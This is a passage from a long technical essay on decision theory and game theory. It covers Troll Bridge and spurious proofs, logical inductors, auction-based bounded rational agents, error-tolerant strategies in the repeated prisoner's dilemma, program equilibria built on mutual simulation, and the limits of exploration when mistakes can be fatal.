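4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if B is provable, B is true, and by Löb's theorem B is provable.

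The agent stays again, this time without a good reason. The argument works for any loss, however small. If the loss from an explosion were only 0.000001, an agent that weighed the risk would cross as long as it gave the bridge more than about a one-in-ten-million chance of being safe. But this agent refuses to cross, whatever probability it gives to having crossed for a bad reason. Changing the rule for ties doesn't help, because the troll can count crossing after a tie as another bad reason.

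The exploring agent faces the problem many times. With a small probability it explores, tossing a coin to decide whether to cross, and otherwise it follows the same rules as before. The troll treats exploration as a bad reason too, so it blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or while arithmetic is inconsistent. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing brings −10 in a certain round, but crosses anyway. It knew that staying was better, so it was either exploring or following the probability-zero rule, which applies only if arithmetic is inconsistent. Either way, the troll blows up the bridge. As before, a proof of B would make B true, so B is provable and the agent crosses only when exploring.

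Its exploration then appears to confirm the proof. If it explores in 5% of rounds, it crosses for a bad reason in 2.5%.

| What the agent does when not exploring | Average payoff when it crosses | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses | 9.49 | 9.25 |
| Stays | −10 | −0.25 |

An agent that stays sees the bridge blow up every time it crosses by mistake, although it would average 9.25 if it crossed on purpose. A simple learner that uses no logic can also get stuck not crossing, but only if it starts that way. If its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough, it crosses, does well and keeps crossing. Good experience with crossing does not protect an agent that can find the proof from getting stuck.

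*Troll Bridge* reports the same result for logical inductors. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced these reasoners, which give a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about the results of long calculations and about their own probabilities, and refine the probabilities over time. A logical inductor does not know all the consequences of its beliefs, so it may take a long time to notice the argument about the bridge. Until then it can cross repeatedly, collecting 10 each time and apparently learning that crossing is safe. Eventually it finds the proof and stops crossing. *Troll Bridge* leaves out the derivation, which is more complicated than those for the other versions.

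The argument needs certainty, or something close to it. In a discussion below *Musings on Exploration*, one participant passes on Eisenstat's observation that Löb's theorem fails if "provable" is replaced with "at least 95% probable". The usual proof combines several provable statements and relies on the result being provable too. This doesn't work for "at least 95% probable", because if P and "if P then Q" are each 95% probable, Q may be only 90% probable. An agent that never became fully certain of anything might therefore escape this argument, though nobody in the discussion shows that it would cross the bridge.

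### Is the agent's reasoning bad?

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* gives a version of the argument that sounds sensible. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do. So the bridge would blow up, and the agent had better stay. Some supporters of proof-based decision theory accept this argument and say that the agent does control whether arithmetic is consistent. They consider the problem unfair and the agent blameless.

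The essay's reply is an example from chess. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She thinks that only bad players put their queens in danger, and that a bad player would bungle the next three moves, so she decides against it. This may be wise if she has separate evidence that she is playing badly today. Her reasoning is circular if she calls the move bad only because she expects to play badly after it, and expects to play badly only because the move is bad.

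After a long exchange, the author concedes that the proof-based agent may be more like the player who has separate evidence. It cannot know that the bridge is safe, and it never takes risks, so only a fault could make it cross. This defence doesn't cover the agent that weighs probabilities, because that agent could cross as a calculated risk and has no independent reason to think that crossing would be foolish. That seems right, and it makes the probabilistic version the more serious problem. Another commenter usefully distinguishes the agent from an onlooker. Somebody who has read the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic has failed and expect an explosion, but the agent should not use that inference to decide whether to cross.

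*Troll Bridge* ends with a dilemma. Agents that use the chicken rule refuse to cross the bridge, but agents without it or something like it can be misled by spurious proofs, even in problems as ordinary as choosing between two bills. Giving up the rule would be worse than keeping it, since spurious proofs are much more common than trolls, but no complete replacement was available.

### Should good decisions need exploration?

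Exploration is useful in a repeated problem because what an agent learns in early rounds helps it later. If the agent faces the problem only once, the only purpose of exploration seems to be to make the calculation work. People take the $10 without ever having to try the $5. Some researchers would therefore prefer a theory based on the ordinary uncertainty of an agent that has not finished thinking and may still find a good argument for either act.

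Exploration can also mislead an agent, as it did the learners in Newcomb's problem, if an act has different results as a rare experiment than as a habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an explorer who applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the applicant's source code and rejects anyone who plans to steal, but tolerates theft as a rare experiment. Suppose the job pays $2,000 a week and a theft brings in another $500. The guard makes $2,500 in the weeks when he steals as an experiment, so he concludes that stealing is better. Once he plans to steal, no interviewer will hire him, and he makes nothing.

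The guard's experiments make stealing look better than it would be as a policy, while the agent's experiments on the bridge make crossing look worse. In both stories, someone responds to the reason for the act as well as to the act itself. More experiments would not correct either error, because each would be done for the same wrong reason.

The value of a rare act is also hard to estimate accurately. *Musings on Exploration* points out that calculating an act's value given that it is done means dividing by the act's probability, which magnifies any error. If an agent explores an act 1% of the time, an error of 0.001 in the estimated probability that it does the act and succeeds becomes an error of 0.1 in the estimated probability that it succeeds when it does the act.

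The same essay nevertheless rejects the troll bridge as an argument against exploration. A troll could punish some feature of almost any method of learning by trial. It can punish randomness if the agent tries acts at random, or crossing when the value of information is high if the agent tries informative acts. It could even punish people for thinking that they feel like doing something unusual to see what happens. Everyone learns about causes by experimenting, so it may be unreasonable to demand good results in a world that punishes experiments.

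The essay suggests that Thompson sampling may be an exception. An agent using this method picks one of its hypotheses at random, in proportion to how probable it finds each, and takes the best action under that hypothesis. There is then no separate exploration step for the troll to look for. But another participant replied that the method still involves randomness, and the author agreed that a troll could punish crossing whenever crossing was not the agent's highest-ranked action.

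The author still dislikes exploration steps, mainly because some experiments are disastrous, and thinks an agent should explore only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by exploring. Defenders reply that the chicken rule does no harm in practice, since a sound agent never has to follow it, and that without it the agent can't reason about other acts at all. They add that a logical inductor can learn mostly from the experiments of similar but simpler agents, which it can simulate, so it rarely needs to take the risk itself. The author answers that in the standard version the agent still keeps exploring forever.

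The chicken rule is easier to defend than random exploration, because random exploration makes an agent do worse in every problem. But the troll bridge counts against both. The probabilistic agent never has to follow its rule, yet having the rule leads it to refuse to cross and lose the benefit of crossing.

### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld and colleagues take a different approach, in which the agent does not have to work out the consequences of acts it will not take. They drop logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent knows every logical and mathematical truth, including what its own program will do. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, with rewards between 0 and 1, and must keep testing any hypothesis that repeatedly predicts a higher reward than the agent estimates. It could avoid these tests by always estimating a reward of 1, so another condition requires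 that, in the long run, its estimates not exceed its actual rewards on average.

Such an agent can choose its acts by auction. Each hypothesis recommends an act and bids the reward it predicts, or its whole wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that overestimates its rewards loses wealth and can no longer bid high. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance every round. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's share adds up without limit over time, so even one that has failed many times can eventually bid enough to be tested again.

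In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the $10 bill is worth 1 and the $5 bill 1/2. A hypothesis that bids 0.8 to take the $5 loses 0.3 each time it wins the auction, while one that bids 1 to take the $10 breaks even. The belief that taking the $10 brings nothing misled the proof-based agent, but it does no harm here, because a hypothesis that promises 0 for the $10 wins no auctions against positive bids and can't stop another hypothesis from bidding 1 for the same act.

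The main theorems describe what happens in the long run.

- If one option always pays at least a certain amount when the agent takes it, and the agent's hypotheses can identify that option and calculate the amount, the agent's average reward will be at least that high. So it learns to take the $10. It also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor foresees its acts.
- If an option's rewards look random to anyone with the agent's computing power, the agent does at least as well on average as it would by always taking that option. It therefore learns to treat a bet on a remote binary digit of π as worth 1/2, and to prefer a certain 0.6.
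- An agent can meet the conditions with only slightly more computing power than its hypotheses have, but it does need more. A hypothesis as powerful as the agent could work out which act the agent was about to choose and promise a reward of 1 for a different one. The agent would never test it.

These guarantees may take a very long time to apply. In one allowance scheme that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Suppose that "take the $5 and expect 1/2" is first on the list, "take the $10 and expect 1" is tenth, and no other hypothesis favours the $10. The tenth hypothesis would need about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to save enough to outbid the first. Other schemes could be faster, but the theorems guarantee nothing about any particular decision.

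Such an agent might not cross the troll's bridge either. If the troll punished every test of the hypothesis "cross and expect 1", the hypothesis would keep overestimating the reward, and the agent could go on rejecting it. In the auction, the agent always acts on the hypothesis with the highest bid, so the troll would have no separate exploration step to punish. But it could punish crossing whenever the winning hypothesis had no record of successful crossings, and then no hypothesis could build up such a record.

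Testing is part of this theory, but randomising is not. Many theories of learning require an agent to minimise regret, which is the difference between what it earned and what some fixed alternative would have earned under the same conditions. In problems where the environment predicts the agent, it can do this reliably only by randomising in a way that the environment can't foresee. Oesterheld and colleagues object to requiring this, and not only because an agent may have no way to randomise. They give a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent takes one box with probability p. One box pays 1/4 + p/2, and both boxes pay p/4 more. The agent's average reward is

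1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p)p/4,

which rises from 0.25 when it always takes both boxes to 0.75 when it always takes one. Its regret about not always taking both is p²/4, which rises from 0 to 0.25. An agent that minimised regret would therefore take both boxes and earn as little as possible.

When two of these agents play a game against each other, they can settle on almost any outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each can guarantee itself 1, this includes cooperating nearly all the time for close to 3 each. They don't cooperate out of fear of later retaliation, because each cares only about its reward in the current round. The proof coordinates their tests so that whenever one agent tests a hypothesis such as "defect and expect 5", the other defects too. The test then brings only 1, and the hypothesis loses credit. The theorem shows that such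 pairs exist, but not that two agents built separately would behave this way. If their tests were independent, an agent that tried defecting would usually find the other cooperating and get the 5 that the hypothesis predicted.

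## The repeated prisoner's dilemma with slips, and programs that simulate each other

Unlike those two learners, players in most accounts of repeated play cooperate because they fear retaliation. That fear can sustain cooperation when nobody knows which round is last, for example when each round is followed by another with a fixed probability.

The best-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma is tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move. With the usual payoffs (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects), two tit-for-tat players who never slip cooperate forever and earn 3 each per round.

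### What a slip does to tit-for-tat

Suppose Ann defects once by accident. In the next round Ben copies her defection while she copies his cooperation, and in the round after that they swap. They keep taking turns defecting, averaging 2.5 each per round, until one of them slips again. If the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating. If the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both then defect until another slip starts them alternating again.

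In the long run, they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes. To check this, let each player slip with probability ε and suppose that all four outcomes were equally likely in the last round. Both players cooperate in the next round if both had cooperated and neither slips, if one had defected and only the player copying that defection slips, or if both had defected and both slip. The probability is

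¼[(1 − ε)² + 2ε(1 − ε) + ε²] = ¼.

The same calculation gives one quarter for each of the other three outcomes, so the proportions stay the same from round to round. They are also the only stable proportions, because slips can lead from any outcome to any other. The average payoff is therefore (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, which doesn't depend on the slip rate. Rarer slips only delay the loss. At ε = 1%, the first slip comes after about 50 rounds on average.

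An agent who always cooperates does better against tit-for-tat than tit-for-tat does against itself, because she never answers a retaliation with another one. At a slip rate of 1%, she averages 2.96.

### Plans that recover

Generous tit-for-tat copies its partner's cooperation but forgives a defection with probability g. More forgiveness ends feuds sooner but makes defecting more attractive. A player who defects once against a generous partner gains 2 immediately, then loses 3 in the next round if the partner retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − g. The defection brings no net gain as long as 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be at most 1/3. At g = 1/3, each accidental defection leads to two more on average before somebody forgives, and a partner who always defects earns 1 + 4g, or about 2.33, per round.

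Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last act after a payoff of 3 or 5 and changes it after 0 or 1. If Ann defects by accident, she gets 5 and defects again, while Ben gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperating.

In contrite tit-for-tat, a player who defects without cause loses good standing and regains it by cooperating while the partner retaliates. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *The logic of contrition*, found that this strategy recovers from mistaken moves much better than tit-for-tat, but is vulnerable to mistakes in perceiving the other player's move. If Ben wrongly thinks that Ann defected, he will consider his retaliation justified and she will consider it unprovoked, so neither will cooperate to make amends.

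The table gives the long-run average when both players follow the same plan and start by cooperating.

| Plan | No slips | 1% slips | 5% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Grim (defect unless both cooperated last time) | 3 | 1.04 | 1.19 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3 | 2.95 | 2.78 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/3 | 3 | 2.97 | 2.86 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 3 | 2.98 | 2.90 |

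Grim does slightly better with more slips, because two Grim players who are both defecting can return to cooperation only if both slip at once. Sixteen plans depend only on the last round and never randomise. According to *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, only three of them cooperate almost all the time with copies of themselves as slips become rare: always cooperating; win-stay, lose-shift; and defecting only after both players defected.

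A plan that recovers from slips must also resist exploitation. A player who defects against win-stay, lose-shift earns 5 and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation. With 1% slips, a player who always defects averages 2.985 against it, more than the 2.951 its followers earn with each other. The plan needs a larger reward for cooperation. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, the plan is an equilibrium for rare slips when b is at least 2c. It also depends on the players moving at the same time. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* reports that if they take turns, every stable cooperative plan that remembers only the last round has to randomise after mutual defection. None of these plans is evolutionarily stable.

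### How mistakes make a plan stable

A plan is evolutionarily stable if, once everybody in a population follows it, rare newcomers with a different plan cannot spread. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum showed in 1987 that no plan without randomisation has this property in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when nobody makes mistakes, because different plans can produce the same behaviour. In a population of tit-for-tat players, someone who always cooperates also earns 3 a round, so selection does not stop such people from becoming common by chance. Once there are enough of them, defectors can spread by exploiting them.

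Two years later, Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) that a constant risk of mistakes changes this. Every sequence of acts then happens sometimes, so any two different plans will eventually behave differently. A plan is stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence. Boyd proved that a modified tit-for-tat meets this condition.

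When a contrite player defects by accident, it cooperates in the next round to make amends. A contrite partner retaliates in that round and gets 5, whereas an unconditional cooperator would get only 3. With 1% slips, the unconditional cooperator therefore earns about 0.02 less per round, and this small difference is enough to stop unconditional cooperation from spreading by chance.

Always defecting also meets Boyd's condition, so mistakes can protect existing cooperation but don't explain how it begins. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin obtained a stronger result in 1990. Their evolutionary analysis, which assumed very rare errors, predicted cooperation. *Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game* finds that mistakes stabilise some forms of conditional cooperation, but only if the benefits of cooperating are neither too low nor too high.

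### People who know that accidents happen

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) tested how people cope with such accidents. Their 384 subjects played on computers at Harvard, and after each round the game continued with probability 7/8. In the main sessions, the computer reversed each intended act with probability 1/8. Players learned when it had changed their own act, but they saw only what their partner had done, not what their partner had intended. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session.

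When cooperating gave the partner only 3 points, always defecting was the only equilibrium, and subjects cooperated in 32% of rounds. At the three higher benefits, they cooperated in 49% to 61%. Fudenberg and colleagues also tested the highest benefit with a lower error rate and with no errors. The table covers each subject's last four games.

| Benefit of 8 points | No errors | Error rate 1/16 | Error rate 1/8 |
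|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Cooperation straight after the partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Return to cooperation after punishing a defection | 19% | 47% | 32% |

People were slower to retaliate when a defection might have been an accident, and in a questionnaire afterwards many gave that possibility as their reason. They were also more willing to resume cooperating. It is less clear why they were more tolerant at an error rate of 1/16 than at 1/8, even though accidents were more common at 1/8, and Fudenberg and colleagues leave this question for later work.

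At the higher error rate, an estimated 20% of subjects played tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, and only 7% played ordinary tit-for-tat. Nobody seemed to use win-stay, lose-shift, although it was an equilibrium in these sessions. Given how others played, it would have earned about 25 points per game, compared with nearly 30 for tit-for-two-tats and 21 for always defecting. Yet 23% of subjects always defected. Some of them almost never tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that it earned more.

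Errors can also turn a tolerant plan into an equilibrium. One such plan cooperates until two consecutive rounds contain a defection, and then defects forever. Without errors, a player facing this plan can defect in the first round without consequences. With errors, that defection is risky, because an accidental defection in the next round would end cooperation for good. At a benefit of 8, the plan is an equilibrium when the error rate is between about 3.3% and 27.8%, but not when it is zero. Tit-for-two-tats earned more but was not an equilibrium in any session, because a player can exploit it by defecting every second round.

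Colin Camerer and colleagues successfully repeated the experiment in 2016, according to the entry on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's atlas of replications. The interpretation of the results is less settled. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalysed the data with a similar plan called Payback, which, unlike tit-for-tat, can be part of an equilibrium. They found that Payback accounts for most of the apparent support for tit-for-tat, so fewer people may have been playing tit-for-tat than first appeared.

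In a follow-up experiment led by Rand and Fudenberg, the computer still reversed some acts, but players could also see what their partner had intended. Cooperation rose to about the level of games without errors, and most players responded only to intentions, using simpler plans with shorter memories. So errors had reduced cooperation mainly because players couldn't tell whether a defection was deliberate. Players who can see intentions can forgive accidental defections without tolerating deliberate ones.

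### Tournaments and evolving populations

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma without errors. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the 63 original programs working again and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Borufsen's program plays much like tit-for-tat but can also break out of alternating retaliation and mutual defection.

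When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves, Borufsen's program took the lead from tit-for-tat, and the average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%. Borufsen's program cooperated 61% of the time and tit-for-tat 70%. Knight and colleagues point out that the comparison is a little unfair to the losers, because many of the original programmers would have added error correction if the rules had included errors.

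Simulations of evolving populations give similar results when players have only simple plans. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) reports that, among plans that react in a fixed way to the partner's last act, repetition stops favouring cooperation as soon as any error is possible. This is unsurprising, because there are only four such plans (always cooperate, always defect, copy the partner or do the opposite), and the copier is tit-for-tat. If players can also randomise, errors gradually reduce the advantage that repetition gives cooperation. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), players can stop checking every act of a partner they have come to trust. This raises cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma most when 2% to 3% of acts go wrong, presumably because players don't retaliate against mistakes they don't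 see.

Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, gave players a much wider choice of strategies. A strategy could set any probability of cooperating between 1 in 10,000 and 9,999 in 10,000 after each possible outcome of the last round, or of the last two. Successful strategies spread by imitation, and players sometimes switched to a random new one. Populations of 100 often got stuck in defection. In populations of 1,000 where players tried a new strategy 1% of the time, cooperation reached its maximum in every version of the prisoner's dilemma where full cooperation was the best outcome.

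Cooperation usually broke down when players drifted towards forgiving too much, the weakness that the mistakes in Boyd's model remove. In Nowak's large populations, a steady supply of new plans maintained diversity and slowed this drift. But the slips in these simulations could be as rare as 1 in 10,000, so the results are weak evidence about what happens at error rates as high as those at Harvard.

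### Programs that read each other's code

Players who meet only once cannot retaliate later, but they may be able to foresee each other's choices. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other's source code before choosing an act. One such program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3, and neither can gain by submitting something else. But two players whose programs differed only in a variable name would defect against each other.

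A program could choose its move by running its opponent and copying the result. But if the opponent works the same way, it starts by running the first program, which runs the opponent again, and neither ever produces an answer.

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a small amount of randomness. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two FairBots meet, each run starts another unless it cooperates outright, so the chain is still going after n runs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. This shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability one, after 1/ε runs on average. The last program to start cooperates, the one that called it copies that move, and so on back to the real player, so both FairBots always cooperate.

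Against a program that always defects, FairBot cooperates only when it doesn't look, so the defector earns

5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

Always defecting against FairBot earns less than the 3 from mutual cooperation if ε is below 1/2. But an opponent can also defect only occasionally, so two FairBots are in equilibrium only if ε is at most 1/3. A rare defection gains the opponent 2, but FairBot copies such defections with probability 1 − ε, and the opponent then loses 3. At ε = 0.4, always defecting earns 2.6, while a program that defects one time in six earns 3.02.

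These numbers are the same as for generous tit-for-tat because FairBot follows the same rule. It always cooperates if it sees cooperation, and cooperates with probability ε if it would have seen defection, so g = ε. This matters if the programs can malfunction. Suppose every run, simulated or real, returns the wrong act 1% of the time.

| ε | Average runs per decision | Payoff of always defecting | Cooperation between FairBots with 1% faults |
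|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1.04 | 66% |
| 5% | 20 | 1.20 | 86% |
| 20% | 5 | 1.80 | 95% |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2.33 | 97% |

A designer who worried only about defectors would make ε tiny. But if programs can make mistakes, a tiny ε lets one mistake spread through a long chain of copying. It also makes the program slow, as *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out.

Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate if they can prove their opponent will, an approach that relies on Löb's theorem. But FairBot never defects against a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn 5. Oesterheld discussed ways around this on the podcast AXRP (2026).

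### A repeated game inside the programs

The chain of simulations works like a repeated game. The innermost run acts first, with no earlier move to respond to, like a player in the first round. Each run further out responds to the move before it, and the outermost run makes the program's actual move. A simulated program has no information about how many runs there are outside its own, just as a player in a game that may end after any round can't tell whether the current round is the last. Backward induction therefore has no known last round to start from.

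Oesterheld used this correspondence to turn other plans for repeated games into programs for a single game. Each run can use only one act by the opponent, so the method works only for plans that depend on that act alone. It works for generous tit-for-tat, but not for tit-for-two-tats, which depends on the opponent's last two acts, or for win-stay, lose-shift, which also depends on the player's own last act.

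The method also runs into trouble with a third player. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, explain why. If each program simulates both of the others whenever it doesn't cooperate outright, every run starts 2(1 − ε) more on average. For ε below 1/2, this number is above 1, so the simulations tend to multiply. The probability h that they all finish satisfies

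h = ε + (1 − ε)h²,

because either the program cooperates outright or both of its simulations have to finish. The solution that applies is h = ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 5%, the programs finish only about one time in 19.

Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids this and is sometimes enough to deter defection. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, suppose each cooperator gives 1 to every player, including herself, and each defector keeps 2 for herself. If one player defects with probability q and the other two programs each copy a randomly chosen opponent, each of those two defects with probability q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε). The first player gains q from her own defections and loses 2q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε) from theirs, so she gains nothing overall by defecting if ε is at most 1/3.

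This works because the punishment can fall on everyone. In another of their examples, players 2 and 3 each choose between sharing, which gives all three players 3, and grabbing 8 for themselves. Player 1 can only take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it grab, player 2 may have grabbed first or may have been punishing player 3. Player 1 has to know which, and a single simulation doesn't show this.

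### Shared randomness

Cooper and colleagues repair the method by letting all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε, and this count, T, is the number of earlier rounds it simulates. It then runs every program, itself included, on copies of the sequence with between 1 and T numbers removed from the front. The simulated programs get a smaller count, so they run as they would in an earlier round. A program with a count of zero acts without simulating anything, so a chain of simulations is at most T steps deep.

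The number of simulations would still grow very quickly if the programs ran each one separately, but most are duplicates. With n players there are only n different runs per round, and a program that stores their results finishes in a reasonable time on average. It also has access to the whole history of simulated play, so it can use strategies that depend on many earlier rounds and can identify who defected first.

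Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs, similar to Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 result on long finite games. If a set of average payoffs is possible in the game and gives every player more than the others could hold her down to, some equilibrium of these programs produces it. As with all folk theorems, many of the outcomes this allows are poor.

Without shared randomness, each program has to draw its own count, and some outcomes become impossible. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everybody gets 9, whatever the third does.

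With shared randomness, the pirates can all cooperate in equilibrium, because two of them can hire lawyers at the same moment. Without it, pirate 1 can defect with probability 3/4, using a random number so far along her own sequence that the simulations never remove it. Each of the other two sees her defect in simulation with probability 3/4, but their simulations are independent of each other and of what she really does. Even if both always respond to a simulated defection by hiring a lawyer, they both hire one only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages 10.75. If they respond by defecting, she averages about 10.66. Both averages are higher than the 10 she would get by cooperating.

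Cooper and colleagues also prove that programs that rely only on simulating each other can't make the pirates cooperate without shared randomness, as long as no program can choose to run forever in response to what its simulations show. A program can follow the strategy of defecting only when its tree of simulations reaches a threshold depth, and only programs with deeper trees will detect this. Suppose pirate 1 sets her threshold at the greatest depth that her tree reaches at least 3/4 of the time. To deter her from defecting that often, pirate 2's tree must be deeper than her threshold at least 3/4 of the time. Pirate 2 could then defect in the same way, so pirate 1's tree would have to be deeper still at least 3/4 of the time. This is impossible, because her threshold is already the greatest depth that her tree reaches that often.

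The impossibility doesn't extend to every game. If each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's act, the folk theorem holds again for payoffs that the players can reach without coordinating their random choices. The game of sharing and grabbing qualifies because its punishments add up, unlike those in the pirate game, where one pirate's lawyer is useless without another's. Player 1 punishes whoever grabbed first, and players 2 and 3 both grab once anyone has. A player who grabs gains 5 but then loses 6 with probability at least 1 − ε, so everybody shares if ε is below 1/6.

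Programs can sometimes make up for the lack of shared randomness by running more than one simulation. In a trust game, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives $6 and can keep it all or return $4. If player 1's program simulates player 2 once and sends the money when the simulated player returns $4, player 2 does best by returning $4 only 3/4 of the time. This earns player 2 an average of $2.25, compared with $2 for always returning $4. If the program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only when both return $4, player 2 does best by always returning it. Exactly which outcomes simulation can support without shared randomness is an open question.

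## Exploration when one mistake can be fatal

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an accidental defection disrupts cooperation for some rounds, but players with a forgiving strategy can recover. After a fatal mistake, there are no later rounds in which to recover. An agent that keeps exploring at random will eventually make a fatal mistake if one is possible, but an agent that never explores may keep avoiding a danger that doesn't exist.

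*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an extreme example of needless caution. It concerns AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI assigns some probability to every computable environment, updates on what it observes, and chooses the act with the highest expected reward, giving later rewards less weight. Simpler environments get more probability, but which ones count as simple depends on the programming language used to describe them. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable plan, there is a programming language that would make AIXI almost certain that departing from the plan leads to permanent ruin.

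Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the agent gives this ruin hypothesis a probability of 99%. A departure is then worth at most 0.01, so the agent keeps to its plan as long as it expects more than that from the plan. It learns nothing about the danger by following the plan, because it would see the same things whether the hypothesis was true or false, so the probability stays at 99% forever. If the task is to predict a sequence of bits and the plan gets only every third bit right, the agent keeps earning 1/3 per step, although it could earn 1/2 by guessing.

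A single slip would settle whether the hypothesis is true. If it is false, the first reward above zero after the slip refutes it, and the agent can look for a better plan. If it is true, the agent never earns anything again. The agent would not slip on purpose, because it expects to lose at least 0.32 by doing so. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that added exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can relieve the problem. Exploration also protected agents from spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem, but there it could cost them at most $5.

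### How much exploration an agent can survive

Suppose that every exploratory act is fatal, and that from step 2 onwards the agent decides independently at each step whether to explore. If it explores at step t with probability 1/t², its chance of surviving to step N is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/N²) = (N + 1)/(2N),

which approaches 1/2 as N grows. If it explores with probability 1/t, its chance is

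1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (N − 1)/N = 1/N,

which falls to zero.

| Chance of exploring at step t | Survival to step 100 | Survival to step 10,000 | Survival forever | Average explorations by step 10,000 if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | Practically 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1/t | 1% | 0.01% | 0 | 8.8 |
| 1/t² | 50.5% | 50.005% | 50% | 0.64 |

If no exploration rate is 1, the agent has a positive chance of surviving forever exactly when the rates add up to a finite number. Its chance of surviving to step N is at most exp(−S), where S is the sum of the rates up to that step, so it falls to zero if S grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the rates after some step add up to less than 1/2. The agent then has a positive chance of surviving until that step and a more than even chance of never exploring after it.

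The same condition determines how often an agent explores when exploration is harmless. With probability 1, the agent explores infinitely often if the sum is infinite and only finitely often if it is finite. So no schedule of independent exploration allows both endless exploration when it is harmless and a chance of survival when it is fatal. The only survivors in the table are agents that never explored. With rates of 1/t², half the agents never explore, which saves them if the ruin hypothesis is true but means they never test it if it is false.

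An agent is likely to survive longer when few exploratory acts are fatal. If one in a hundred is fatal, an agent that explores at rate 1/t has an 87% chance of reaching step 1,000,000. Its chance of survival still tends to zero, but it stays above one half until about step 2 × 10³⁰.

### An agent that has to try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a more general result, which doesn't require exploration to be random or always fatal. It applies to agents that eventually become optimal in every computable environment. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in each of these environments, the gap between its expected future reward and the best it could still achieve shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over time shrinks to zero.

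An agent can meet this standard even after a disastrous mistake. If it is in an inescapable trap, it meets the standard easily, because no other plan would do any better from there. But the standard requires a lot of exploration, because some computable environments offer opportunities very rarely. If an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t and can try something only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it has a 29% chance of never trying it. Exploring at this rate can therefore be too little for the agent to be optimal, even when it is too much for the agent to survive.

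The theorem states that, with probability 1, any event either happens to such an agent or becomes inaccessible. The event of most interest is the agent's destruction, which remains accessible if the agent keeps encountering some recognisable situation in which following a certain computable plan for a fixed number of steps would destroy it with at least some fixed probability. If no such situation keeps recurring, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated. For weakly optimal agents, destruction can remain accessible under the theorem, but only in situations that become ever rarer.

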